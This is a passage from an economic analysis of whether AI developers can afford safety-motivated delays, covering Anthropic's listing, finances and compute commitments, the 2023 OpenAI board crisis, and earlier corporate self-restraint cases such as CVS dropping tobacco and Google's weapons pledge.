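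There was plenty of other news. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes as of that day's close, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated summary, lists an analyst's estimate that Anthropic's annualized revenue could reach $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October. It classes the delay as bad news for the shares. Nolan also reports weekend rumors that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts doubted them. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply the same day, which would make sense if investors believed the rumors and expected more demand for protection.

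EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that the shares were up more than 3% before the market opened and connected the rise to the index change. Nolan puts the rise at roughly 7% when the market opened. More than half of the day's gain came after the opening, when investors already knew about the delay, so that part was more likely due to index funds or other buyers than to Amodei's essay.

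Even a perfect event study would have trouble detecting the cost of a modest delay. Anthropic had roughly 13.4 billion shares outstanding, judging by its market value on the first day of trading. A profit sacrifice of $0.7 billion would be worth about five cents a share, and the costlier version of the delay, at $4 billion, about 30 cents. The share price moved by $14.57 on November 30, so investors could have marked the shares down by the full cost of the delay without anyone noticing.

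A severe penalty is easier to rule out. If investors had expected the delay to reduce the company's value by 10%, the day's other news would have had to raise the share price by nearly 29% to produce the actual rise. That is unlikely, even for such a volatile share. Investors apparently did not believe that a six-week delay would make Anthropic lose its place among the leading developers.

Investors may have expected a pause like this. Amodei had called for a slower pace in September and had promised on the day of the listing to take as long as safety required, so people who disliked the idea could have chosen not to buy shares. The company was also postponing the training of a model that was not yet ready to sell. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei described delays in launching models as costly. Investors would probably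 mind more if Anthropic withheld a finished model while a rival was taking its customers.

Three days after the announcement, Anthropic's shares reached their highest close so far. That night they fell about 3% on a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI, a competitor, was nearly 20% short of its revenue target. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German investors' article, says the report raised fears that AI investments would take longer to pay off.

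## Whether funders and employees can stop restraint by leaving

Advertising paid for Zuckerberg's plans, so Meta could ignore investors who sold their shares. A company is easier to threaten if it depends on new investment or on a few hundred employees who could work elsewhere. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman and did so in November 2023, but such threats led it to agree to his return within five days.

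### Five days at OpenAI

The board dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Fan and Nguyen cite a source who traced the conflict to a difference in culture between Altman and Brockman, who favored commercial growth, and Ilya Sutskever, a director and the chief scientist, who favored the nonprofit mission.

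Investors and employees objected almost at once. By Saturday there were reports that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back. On Sunday it instead hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. He replaced Mira Murati, whom the board had chosen two days earlier. On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there.

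The same day, most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures from 700 employees, while Fried and Reiter give 700 out of 770. Murati and Sutskever both signed, though Sutskever had voted for the dismissal. By Wednesday Altman and Brockman had their jobs back, but not their seats on the board. Of the directors who had dismissed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

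Microsoft did not need to withdraw its money, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI. But Microsoft assured OpenAI's staff that it had a job for every one of them, and its chief technology officer promised to match their pay. People who resign in protest usually have to find new jobs separately and give up shares they have not yet earned. Microsoft's offer removed most of these obstacles, which made the staff's threat to leave much easier to believe.

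### Money, loyalty or distrust

The staff had a strong financial reason to act. Investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. An employee with $2 million in shares, for example, could have expected to sell some of them soon, but the company's collapse would have made them worthless.

People who care little about the dispute can also join a threat like this. If 100 engineers leave, the company's products become harder to build and its shares lose value. Everyone else then has less reason to stay, so more people leave. In a bank run, depositors likewise withdraw their money because others are doing so. About 91% of the staff signed, but they may have had different motives.

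In the letter, the signatories wrote that the directors were not competent to oversee OpenAI and had "undermined our mission and company". They also rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety. Employees worried about their shares would probably have written something similar. But the complaint was reasonable, since the board had removed a successful chief executive without warning and told staff almost nothing about why. Sutskever's signature is also hard to explain by money alone, because three days earlier he had been willing to risk the company's value.

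Many employees may simply have been loyal to Altman. They asked for his return and said they would follow him. Their loyalty is hard to judge because Microsoft's offer to hire them let them show it with little risk, and they never had to carry out their threat to leave.

How employees would react to a safety delay depends on which of these motives drove them. Employees who acted for money would resist any decision that put their shares in similar danger. Loyal employees might accept a delay if the leader they followed had ordered it, and those who distrusted the board might accept one from directors who explained their reasons. At Anthropic, the founders would probably order the delay themselves, so employees' loyalty would help them. The OpenAI crisis cannot show which motive was strongest, because dismissing Altman threatened the staff's money, their leader and their trust in the board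 at once.

A three-month delay would also cost employees far less than the collapse of their company. If the delay cut the share price by 0.7%, as in the earlier example of a $100 billion company, the employee with $2 million in shares would lose $14,000. Few people would resign over that, though more might leave if the company stopped releasing models and could not say when it would start again.

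### Why selling shares does little

Investors usually leave by selling their shares to other investors, so the company loses no cash. Suppose a share pays $10 a year forever and investors want a 10% return, which makes the share worth $100. Some investors then sell because they disapprove of the company. If everyone else still wants 10%, they will buy whenever the price drops below $100 and push it back up. Selling raises the company's cost of capital only if the buyers demand a discount.

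They may want a small one, because they end up owning more of the company than they would like. In the standard model of how investors weigh risk against return, the extra return they ask for is:

extra return = *A* × σ² × (1 − ρ²) × *x* × α/(1 − α)

The company makes up a fraction *x* of the market, and investors who own a fraction α of all investors' wealth refuse to hold its stock. The remaining investors have to put *x*/(1 − α) of their wealth into the company instead of *x*, an increase of *x*α/(1 − α). The stock has volatility σ and correlation ρ with other stocks. These investors can offset some of its risk by holding less of similar companies, which leaves a variance of σ²(1 − ρ²). *A* measures how much they dislike risk.

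The table uses invented values for a large, volatile company: 2% of the market, 40% volatility, a correlation of 0.6 and *A* = 2.5.

| Share of wealth refusing to hold the company | Extra return demanded | New price of the $100 share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 percentage points | $99.43 |
| 50% | 0.51 percentage points | $95.13 |
| 80% | 2.05 percentage points | $83.00 |

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen made a similar calculation for ethical investors in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). They estimated that selling shares had changed the cost of capital by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to affect what companies do. The result depends on how much money ethical investors control, how large the companies they avoid are, and how closely those companies' returns follow the rest of the market. Berk and van Binsbergen advise ethical investors to keep their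 shares and use their votes.

The effect is different when investors sell because a delay will reduce profits, since buyers also expect lower profits. If the delay takes 1% off the company's expected profits, the share price should fall by about 1%, and anyone who buys at the new price can still expect a 10% return. The company has to issue about 1% more shares to raise the same amount of money, but its caution doesn't otherwise make raising money more expensive. The price would fall further only if investors expected more delays or lost confidence in the people running the company.

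Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared selling shares with voting in *Exit vs. Voice* (2021). They found that if most investors care even slightly about harm to others, voting leads to the best result for society, whereas selling does so only if everyone cares a great deal. Suppose a delay would lose an AI company $700 million but spare the public $6 billion of expected harm. An investor who owns a millionth of the company would lose $700. If her vote decides the matter, she will choose the delay even if she cares only slightly about strangers. If she sells her shares, she just passes them to someone else. Broccardo and her colleagues also found that when most investors are selfish, selling does more good than voting, though it still usually falls short of the best result.

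Outside investors at founder-controlled AI developers cannot outvote the founders. Whether they want faster releases or more testing, they can only leave, which is a weaker way to influence the company than voting.

### Refusing new money

A funder who refuses to provide new money can do more damage, because the company never receives the cash. Suppose a developer needs $30 billion to finish a data center and its only willing investor withdraws. The developer must find another investor, stop building or accept the first one's terms. The threat is strongest when the company will soon run out of money and nobody else would invest on better terms.

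*A model of strategic sustainable investment* (2024) shows how investors could encourage restraint. In the model, a purely profit-seeking company may cut its emissions to attract investors who care about the environment, but it has to keep emissions down for some time before they invest. The incentive is weaker if the company can also raise money from ordinary commercial investors. Likewise, an AI developer that wanted to delay a release would have less to fear from losing impatient funders if patient ones could replace them.

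OpenAI accepted a condition of this kind in 2025, when investors led by SoftBank agreed to provide up to $40 billion, or up to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October, replacing investors' capped returns with ordinary shares, and SoftBank paid the full amount. The nonprofit still kept control of the board. The condition evidently gave OpenAI a powerful reason to change who received the profits, but it left the directors free to put safety first.

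Funders could attach similar conditions to revenue or release dates, but investors competing to buy shares have little power to insist on them. At Anthropic's listing, investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to a PitchBook analyst quoted in The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). If they wanted every share they ordered, Anthropic could have lost most of its buyers and still sold every share. But investors often order more than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order, so the real margin was probably smaller.

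OpenAI held back a new model in late September 2026 because of poor results in safety evaluations, the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* reports. In October it was moving quickly to secure commitments from investors, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), and it was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI apparently did not expect holding back the model to put investors off.

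### Anthropic's cash and its promises

Anthropic has enough cash to carry out a three-month delay even if funders refused to give it more. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The listing was due to bring in about $79.4 billion for the company and the private sale another $26 billion, for a total of about $237 billion before fourth-quarter spending. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) notes that even in June, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with larger cash reserves.

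The company has also promised to spend far more than that. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives this schedule for its purchases and leases, most of them for computing:

| Period | Amount due | Average per quarter (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $17.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $29.3 billion |
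| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $7.5 billion |

If Anthropic earned nothing at all and had no other expenses, $237 billion would cover these payments for about two years and five months.

Most of the contracts are hard to escape. In September, when they totaled $518 billion, Anthropic said that about 80% of that was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. If Anthropic uses less computing from Google than it promised, it must pay Google the difference. About $213.8 billion of the later total is less firm because it depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, Infobae reports. Anthropic can also end its deal with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from March 2027.

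Fixed contracts raise the cost of a delay because the company cannot cut its spending when sales fall. Suppose a developer has quarterly sales of $17 billion and a computing bill of $8 billion, and a delay reduces both its sales and its need for computing by 10%. Under a fixed contract, it loses $1.7 billion in sales but still pays the full computing bill, including $800 million for computing it no longer needs.

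| Effect of the delay (invented, in billions) | Computing rented as needed | Computing paid for regardless of use |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | $1.7 | $1.7 |
| Savings on computing | $0.8 | $0 |
| Lost profit | $0.9 | $1.7 |

During a delay, Anthropic could probably recover some of the difference by moving some computers from training to serving customers who wanted more of its existing models. Its prospectus says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of the year went to serving customers. Anthropic could instead use the computers to run more safety tests.

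A delay could cost more if it slowed the company's growth. Suppose Anthropic's revenue grows by 12% a quarter from $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue would reach about $30.0 billion in the last quarter of 2027, slightly more than the average quarterly payment due from then on. If a delay cost the company one quarter of growth, revenue would instead be $26.7 billion, about $2.6 billion less than that payment, and the company would also have to cover staff and other costs. Its cash could cover such a gap for a long time, but not if growth stopped altogether.

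Anthropic's profits offer less protection than its adjusted third-quarter figure of $1.8 billion suggests. That figure leaves out some costs, and Infobae reports an actual operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Many of Anthropic's customers can also leave more easily than it can leave its suppliers. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers could reduce or cancel their spending at any time.

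One funding agreement makes slow growth more expensive for Anthropic. The company may issue up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are debt that can be converted into shares, to the chip company Broadcom to cover lease payments. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, that would add about $1.7 billion a year, as much as the hypothetical delay costs in lost sales. Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, so a $1 billion note would buy shares worth about $1.18 billion. A board considering a delay would want to know how close the company was to missing the revenue conditions.

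According to EconoTimes, Amodei told a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic planned around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning that it expected to do better about nine times out of ten. If it still plans this way, it should usually be able to afford a modest delay. But it has made many more commitments since then, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* reports that the company has warned investors it may need more financing sooner than expected.

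On the day of the listing, Amodei said that the company's stronger finances "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", according to Hindustan Times. The new cash gives Anthropic more freedom to refuse funders' demands for the next year or two. A much longer pause, or one that stopped the company's growth, would use up that cash and make Anthropic depend on funders again when its revenue was lowest.

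### Employees who want more caution

Employees also press companies to be more careful. In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter calling for caution. More people signed it than signed the OpenAI letter, but they were spread across an industry in which Anthropic alone employs about 5,300. A company can keep operating when a minority of its staff disagrees, but OpenAI could hardly have continued without nine-tenths of its employees.

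Some employees have gone further and resigned. The New Republic reports that the researcher Zoë Hitzig quit OpenAI in February 2026 because it had introduced advertisements in its free service. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, and several of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers left after the 2023 crisis to start companies. Resignations can embarrass a company and deprive it of rare skills. They also leave fewer cautious people inside it, and those who start rival developers add to the competition that makes waiting expensive.

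Equity pay makes quitting in protest costly. An engineer who leaves with $3 million in unvested shares usually forfeits all of them, while one who stays and signs a letter keeps them. OpenAI's staff would have lost much less by leaving in 2023 because Microsoft had promised to hire them. Employees who wanted a slower release would need a similar offer to limit their losses, and rivals have less reason to hire people who want to slow down.

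Anthropic's employees have their own reasons to stay. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that they could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the listing and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must arrange sales at least 30 days ahead, and many must do so 60 days ahead, so they cannot sell as soon as they hear about a delay. An employee who had sold a tenth of a $5 million holding would lose $450,000 if a decision then cut the share price by 10%. She would have a good reason to object, but resigning would not recover the money.

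If she had pledged half of her remaining shares to charity, the causes she supports would lose $225,000 of that amount. Like the founders who made such pledges, she might mind that as much as losing the money herself.

The listing may gradually give employees more independence. Someone who has sold several million dollars of shares can afford to resign over a dangerous release or a delay she considers pointless. She can also afford to stay and argue, because she no longer needs the company's next product to make her rich.

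## How earlier cases of corporate self-restraint ended

In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter objecting to Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the American military. Google responded by letting the contract run out and pledging not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the pledge in 2025. Other companies have held back for longer, and seven well-known cases give some idea of why. The case of CVS, a drugstore chain that stopped selling tobacco in 2014, is the most useful because researchers measured whether its customers then smoked less or bought cigarettes elsewhere.

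### What CVS gave up

CVS expected to lose about $2 billion a year in sales from dropping tobacco, or about 1.6% of its 2013 revenue. Chain Store Age attributes $1.5 billion of this to tobacco and $500 million to other products that tobacco customers bought. CVS put the cost at 17 cents a share per year. Lincoln Daily News' *CVS to become first major U.S. drugstore to drop cigarettes* reports that analysts expected the company to earn $4.47 a share in 2014. The loss was therefore nearly 4% of expected profit, well within the 10% that Elhauge would allow managers to sacrifice.

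Drug Store News reports that CVS left its profit forecasts unchanged when it dropped tobacco, and PBS reports that the company expected other opportunities to make up the loss. Its chief medical officer, Troyen Brennan, thought the decision would help it make deals with physicians. CVS was also expanding its walk-in clinics and its business of managing prescription drug plans, and selling cigarettes helped neither. A board that recorded these reasons would have had little to fear from a lawsuit.

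In the last three months of 2014, the first full quarter after CVS stopped selling tobacco, its same-store sales outside the pharmacy fell by 7.2%. CVS Health (2015) estimated that losing tobacco sales and the purchases that went with them lowered the figure by about eight percentage points. The whole company's operating profit still rose by 4.7%.

It is unclear whether CVS ever recovered the lost profit. In *What Happens When a Retailer Drops a Product Category?*, Goli and Chintagunta (2021) studied an unnamed national pharmacy chain whose dates for dropping tobacco match CVS's. Nonsmokers visited the chain more often after the change, but their purchases did not seem to cover what it lost from smokers. Foster School of Business' *Unhealthy Sales* puts the fall in the chain's store sales at up to 4%. These figures leave out any contracts that CVS won from employers and insurers because it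 looked more like a health care company, and those contracts may have made up for the loss.

None of CVS's large rivals followed it in giving up tobacco. About two dozen state legal officials were pressing drugstores to stop selling it, but Walmart and Kroger told Ohio's attorney general that they would continue, according to CBS News' *CVS ends tobacco sales, but rivals aren't following*. Walgreens argued that pharmacies made only 4% of tobacco sales, so a ban would hardly affect smoking. Walgreens also had more to lose because it was smaller. The Washington Times (2014) reports that it had little more than half of CVS's sales, and Rite Aid about a fifth. Convenience Store News' *CVS Still Stands Alone in Quitting Tobacco* adds that growth in CVS's prescription-plan business more than made up for the lost cigarette sales, and that chains without such a business still needed tobacco. CVS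 could afford to stop because most of its money came from other business, and Meta and Alphabet could afford to delay a model for much the same reason.

A year later 79% of American pharmacies still sold tobacco, according to Truth Initiative, an anti-smoking organization. In 2019 Walgreens and Rite Aid still relied on cigarettes to bring people into their stores (Wahba, 2019, *Why Can't Drugstores Quit Cigarettes?*).

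### Whether people smoked less

CVS's own researchers studied what happened to smokers after the chain stopped selling tobacco. *Impact of CVS Pharmacy’s Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)* (Polinski, Howell and colleagues, 2017) used records from households that scan everything they buy, at any shop. The researchers sorted 8,952 cigarette-buying households by where they had shopped in the three months before CVS stopped selling tobacco, and followed them for a year. A household counted as having stopped buying cigarettes if it bought none for six months.

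| Where the household had bought cigarettes | Households | Average packs in three months | Stopped buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at CVS | 185 | 13 | 31% |
| At CVS and elsewhere | 453 | 41 | 11% |
| Only elsewhere | 8,314 | 30 | 19% |

Households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS bought fewer to begin with, so more of them would probably have stopped anyway. After adjusting for this and for income, education and similar factors, Polinski and colleagues found that these households were 38% more likely to stop buying cigarettes than households that had never bought them at CVS. The sample was small, and the true figure could plausibly lie between 6% and 81%. Households that had bought cigarettes both at CVS and elsewhere were no more likely to stop than those that had never bought them at CVS.

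By a rough calculation, CVS's decision led about 16 households to stop buying cigarettes, or 2.5% of the 638 that had bought them at CVS. Most of the others presumably went to another shop. Of the 185 households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS, 58 stopped buying them. If the decision made stopping 38% more likely, about 42 of those would have stopped without it, which leaves 16.

The same study also compared 13 states where CVS had at least 15% of the market with three states where it had no stores. It estimated that each smoker in the 13 states bought 5.3 fewer packs over eight months, or 95 million fewer in total, and described this as a 1% reduction. This estimate is shakier, since it counts a gradual decline in purchases but leaves out an immediate rise of 0.52 packs per smoker per month because the rise was not statistically significant. If the rise was real and lasted all eight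 months, it would cancel about 4.2 of the 5.3 packs. The percentage is also odd, because 5.3 packs would be 1% of purchases only if the average smoker bought more than two packs a day.

CVS paid for the study, and its employees wrote it. Several of them owned CVS stock. Brennan, who helped write the study, said it proved the decision had "a powerful public health impact", according to Pharmacy Times.

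Independent researchers found less. In Goli and Chintagunta's data, smokers who had shopped at the chain made fewer trips for cigarettes but bought more each time. Their *Online Appendix A* is inconsistent about whether the larger purchases made up for the missing trips fully, as its text states, or only in part, as a caption states. *Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior* (2020) used a national telephone survey and found that attempts to quit rose by about 2.2% in counties with many CVS stores, compared with counties with none. It found no change in how many smokers smoked every day.

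CVS's decision to stop selling cigarettes therefore seems to have helped a few people, mainly those who bought them on impulse or had no other regular shop, and to have moved most of the sales to other shops. About 250,000 American shops sold tobacco. An AI developer has far fewer competitors, but its customers can reach them online.

Local laws stopped tobacco sales at pharmacies that had refused to follow CVS. By June 2018, 160 towns and cities in Massachusetts had banned tobacco sales in pharmacies. Goli and Chintagunta estimate that the bans cost the affected stores about 2.5% of their non-tobacco revenue. According to a UC Davis policy brief, California has 65 similar laws, and most other chains still sell tobacco wherever the law allows it.

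### Guns at Dick's Sporting Goods

In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Dick's Sporting Goods had legally sold him a shotgun, though not the weapon he used. Two weeks later the chain stopped selling assault-style rifles and high-capacity magazines, and said it would no longer sell any gun to people under 21. Retail Dive notes that the main Dick's stores had already stopped selling the rifles after an earlier school shooting, so the rifle ban affected only the company's 35 Field & Stream stores.

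Berrien, in *Dick's Sporting Goods Curbed Firearm Sales in 2018*, cites a Bloomberg estimate that the restrictions cost the company $150 million in 2018, while Fortune (2019) puts the cost at about $300 million. These figures are 1.8% and 3.6% of that year's sales of roughly $8.4 billion. The share of profit was probably smaller because guns have slim margins, although hunters who stayed away also stopped buying other things. Many of them went to Cabela's, Bass Pro and local dealers.

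Dick's shares fell by as much as 10% in August 2018 after the company reported weak sales. *Fear & Loading* (2018), in the National Rifle Association's magazine American Rifleman, blamed the gun policy, but Dick's was also selling much less Under Armour clothing. Investors could not have removed the chief executive, Ed Stack, because he held most of the votes through a special class of shares. By October 2019 he had gone further, pulling all guns from more than 100 stores and destroying about $5 million worth of rifles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). Destroying the rifles meant no other shop could sell them, but experts quoted by Frankel, Bhattarai and Siegel (2018), in *Dick's Sporting Goods joins chorus for gun control, stops selling assault-style rifles*, had not expected the original policy to have much effect on how easily Americans could get guns.

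### Three companies whose investors lost patience

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, listed its shares in 2015 while holding a B Corp certificate, which a nonprofit awards to companies that meet social and environmental standards. Etsy spent generously on staff and social programs. It lost about $30 million in 2016 on revenue of $365 million, and Amazon had opened a rival marketplace for crafts. In May 2017 an investment firm with about 2% of the shares publicly demanded changes. The same day, Etsy announced it was replacing its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with Josh Silverman, a member of its board. Within two months it had cut more than a fifth of its jobs. It later let the B Corp certificate lapse because keeping it would have required becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC). In 2018 it made a profit of $77 million.

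Emmanuel Faber, who ran the French food company Danone, had stronger legal backing. In June 2020 about 99% of the votes cast at its annual meeting favored making it an *entreprise à mission*, a French company that writes social and environmental aims into its articles. Faber told the stockholders that they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman. Nine months later the board removed him, after two investment funds, the larger with about 3% of the shares, had complained that Danone's returns trailed those of Nestlé and Unilever. Danone kept its new legal status, which had not prevented investors from changing the management.

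The profit either company had sacrificed is hard to estimate. Etsy's critics objected to its costs in general, and Danone's sales had suffered when the pandemic closed restaurants and reduced demand for bottled water. Both cases show that investors can remove executives known for social commitments when results are poor, but not that the commitments caused the poor results.

The oil company BP made a much larger promise in August 2020, when its new chief executive, Bernard Looney, said that it would cut oil and gas output by about 40% by 2030, from 2.6 million barrels a day in 2019, and spend ten times as much on low-carbon energy. BP presented the plan as a profitable change of business, and its shares rose that day even though it halved its dividend. Some of the cut in output would only have changed who owned the oil fields. For example, BP sold its Alaskan business to the private company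 Hilcorp, which kept pumping.

Then Russia invaded Ukraine and energy prices soared. BP made a record profit of nearly $28 billion in 2022, and in February 2023 it reduced the planned cut to 25%. Looney resigned that September for not fully disclosing relationships with colleagues. In February 2025 his successor dropped the cut and said output would grow. Elliott, an activist hedge fund, had recently built a stake of almost 5%, but the retreat had begun two years before its involvement became public. ExxonMobil and Chevron had kept expanding, and Shell had abandoned a milder plan to let its oil output decline. BP's shares had lagged behind those of its American rivals, so producing less oil looked like giving up profit.

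### Technology companies and the state

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three technology companies limited their facial recognition business within four days. IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon stopped police from using its software for a year to give Congress time to pass rules, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police departments until there was a national law.

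The companies gave up very little revenue. Microsoft said it was not selling facial recognition to American police departments anyway, and one of Amazon's best-known police customers, a sheriff's office in Oregon, had been paying about $7 a month. Specialist companies such as Clearview AI kept selling the technology. Clearview later claimed more than 3,100 American law-enforcement customers, though many of them might never have used the larger companies' software.

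Congress passed no law. Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021, and in 2024 Microsoft explicitly barred American police from using one of its AI services for facial recognition. But in 2023 IBM won a British government contract worth about £55 million for a biometric system that was due to include facial matching. IBM said this did not conflict with its pledge.

Google's weapons pledge also cost little at first. The Maven contract was reportedly worth $9 million, and some managers hoped it would grow to $250 million a year, about 0.2% of Alphabet's 2018 revenue. Google also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, partly because of its new principles. Other companies, including the data-analysis software maker Palantir, took over the work on Maven.

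In February 2025 Google removed the pledge from its principles. Its executives wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. No court or investor had forced the change, and the founders had enough votes to keep the pledge. Five months later the Pentagon gave Google a contract worth up to $200 million.

### What the seven cases have in common

| Case | What the company gave up | Who held the votes | What rivals did | How long it lasted | What ended or preserved it |
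|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVS, tobacco | About 1.6% of revenue | Scattered stockholders | Kept selling and gained some customers | Since 2014 | Growth in its other businesses helped preserve it |
| Dick's, guns | 1.8% to 3.6% of revenue | The chief executive | Gun specialists took customers | Since 2018 | The chief executive's commitment and votes preserved it |
| Etsy, social spending | No reliable figure | Scattered stockholders | Amazon opened a competing market | About two years after listing | Investors and new management ended much of it |
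| Danone, social mission | No reliable figure | Scattered stockholders | Earned better returns | Faber lasted nine months after the vote | Investors and the board removed him; the legal status survived |
| BP, oil and gas output | A planned 40% of output | Scattered stockholders | American rivals expanded | Two and a half years before the first retreat, four and a half in all | High energy prices, investors and new management ended it |
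| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, facial recognition | Almost nothing | Mostly scattered stockholders | Specialists kept selling | Amazon and Microsoft extended their limits; IBM's were looser | Low cost helped preserve it |
| Google, weapons | At most about 0.2% of revenue on Maven, more if it had won the cloud contract | The founders | Took over the work | Almost seven years | Management ended it, citing competition |

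Small sacrifices mostly outlasted large ones. BP planned by far the largest and started to retreat within three years, while CVS, Dick's, Amazon and Microsoft gave up little and kept their commitments. Google also gave up little at first but dropped its pledge, probably because military AI grew from a minor business in 2018 to a major one by 2025, which made the pledge more expensive to keep. By contrast, Wahba reports that American cigarette sales fell from about 293 billion in 2012 to 253 billion in 2017, so staying out of that market probably cost CVS less each year.

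The three-month delay in the earlier example would cost Anthropic $1.7 billion in sales, or about 2.5% of a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. That share falls between what CVS gave up and the highest estimate for Dick's. But Anthropic's market resembles Google's more than CVS's, since each new generation of models has brought in more money than the last, so a developer that could afford one delay might find the next much harder to afford.

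Investors stepped in at companies that were already disappointing them. Etsy was losing money, and Danone and BP had fallen behind their competitors. CVS's profits were rising, and nobody tried to remove its managers for ending cigarette sales. This fits Bebchuk and Tallarita's argument that weak share prices attract activists. So a careful AI company may be safest from investors while it is growing fast, which is also when a delay costs it most.

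Founder control mattered less than one might expect. Stack's control protected the gun policy at Dick's because he believed in the policy, but Google's founders did not use their votes to keep the weapons pledge. CVS kept to its decision without a controlling stockholder.

It may also matter whether a company has already taken the losses from its restraint. Stack told Fortune that the customers who were angry with Dick's were gone for good, so selling the rifles again would have recovered only some of the lost sales. BP, by contrast, had promised to cut output over ten years and could still cancel most of the cuts.

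### Restraint that leaves no record

Which obstacle to restraint looks most important depends partly on which cases are chosen. No court ended any of these seven, which seems to support the view that markets stop restraint before the law does, but these are famous cases that people remember because something dramatic happened. Judges would seem to be the main obstacle in a list drawn from law reports, which would include *Dodge v. Ford*, while parent companies would in a list of public quarrels, which would include Ben & Jerry's.

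The larger difficulty is that the known cases include only restraint that companies announced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 companies could each reduce some harm by giving up profit. At 60 of them, managers never raise the idea because they see that rivals would take the business. At another 30, a lawyer advises against it before it reaches the board. The other ten announce a policy, and investors later force five of them to drop it. A researcher who could see only the announced policies would conclude that investors are the main limit, although competition stopped twelve times as many companies and legal advice six times as many.

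Companies that announce restraint are likely to be the ones that can best afford it. CVS stopped selling tobacco when its other businesses were growing, so its experience is weak evidence of how Rite Aid would have fared if it had done the same.

Small companies are missing too. In *Why California retailers stop selling tobacco products*, McDaniel and Malone (2011) found seven grocery stores and pharmacies that had given up tobacco years before CVS did. Researchers had not previously asked such shops why they stopped. Even a complete count of shops that no longer sold cigarettes would be hard to interpret, because some may have closed. *Longitudinal Trends in Tobacco Availability, Tobacco Advertising, and Ownership Changes* found that shops going out of business was the most common reason for the fall in the number of tobacco retailers in Albany, New York, between 2003 and 2015.

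A fairer test would start with every company that faced the same choice, including those that did nothing. Pharmacy tobacco sales come closest to allowing this, because anyone can see which pharmacies still sell tobacco. Outsiders cannot make a similar list of AI developers, because a developer that decides against training a dangerous model may never tell anyone that it considered training one.

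## What happened when AI developers paused or withheld models

AI developers have announced several decisions to pause or withhold models, most of them in 2026. These cases give some idea of what a company loses by waiting and who tries to stop it from waiting.

### Before ChatGPT

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for spam and fake news. It published larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had built and released their own copy. The delay cost OpenAI little because it had no product to sell, and Microsoft still invested $1 billion in the company in July.

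Google's researchers had built a capable chatbot by 2020, but executives kept it from the public because it could give false or offensive answers and damage the company's reputation. A chatbot might also have drawn people away from the search engine that earned most of Google's money, so withholding it protected Google as well as the public. Two of the researchers left in 2021 to start a chatbot company, and in November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google hurried to show its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard making a factual error, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google's advertising profits let it survive the mistake and catch up.

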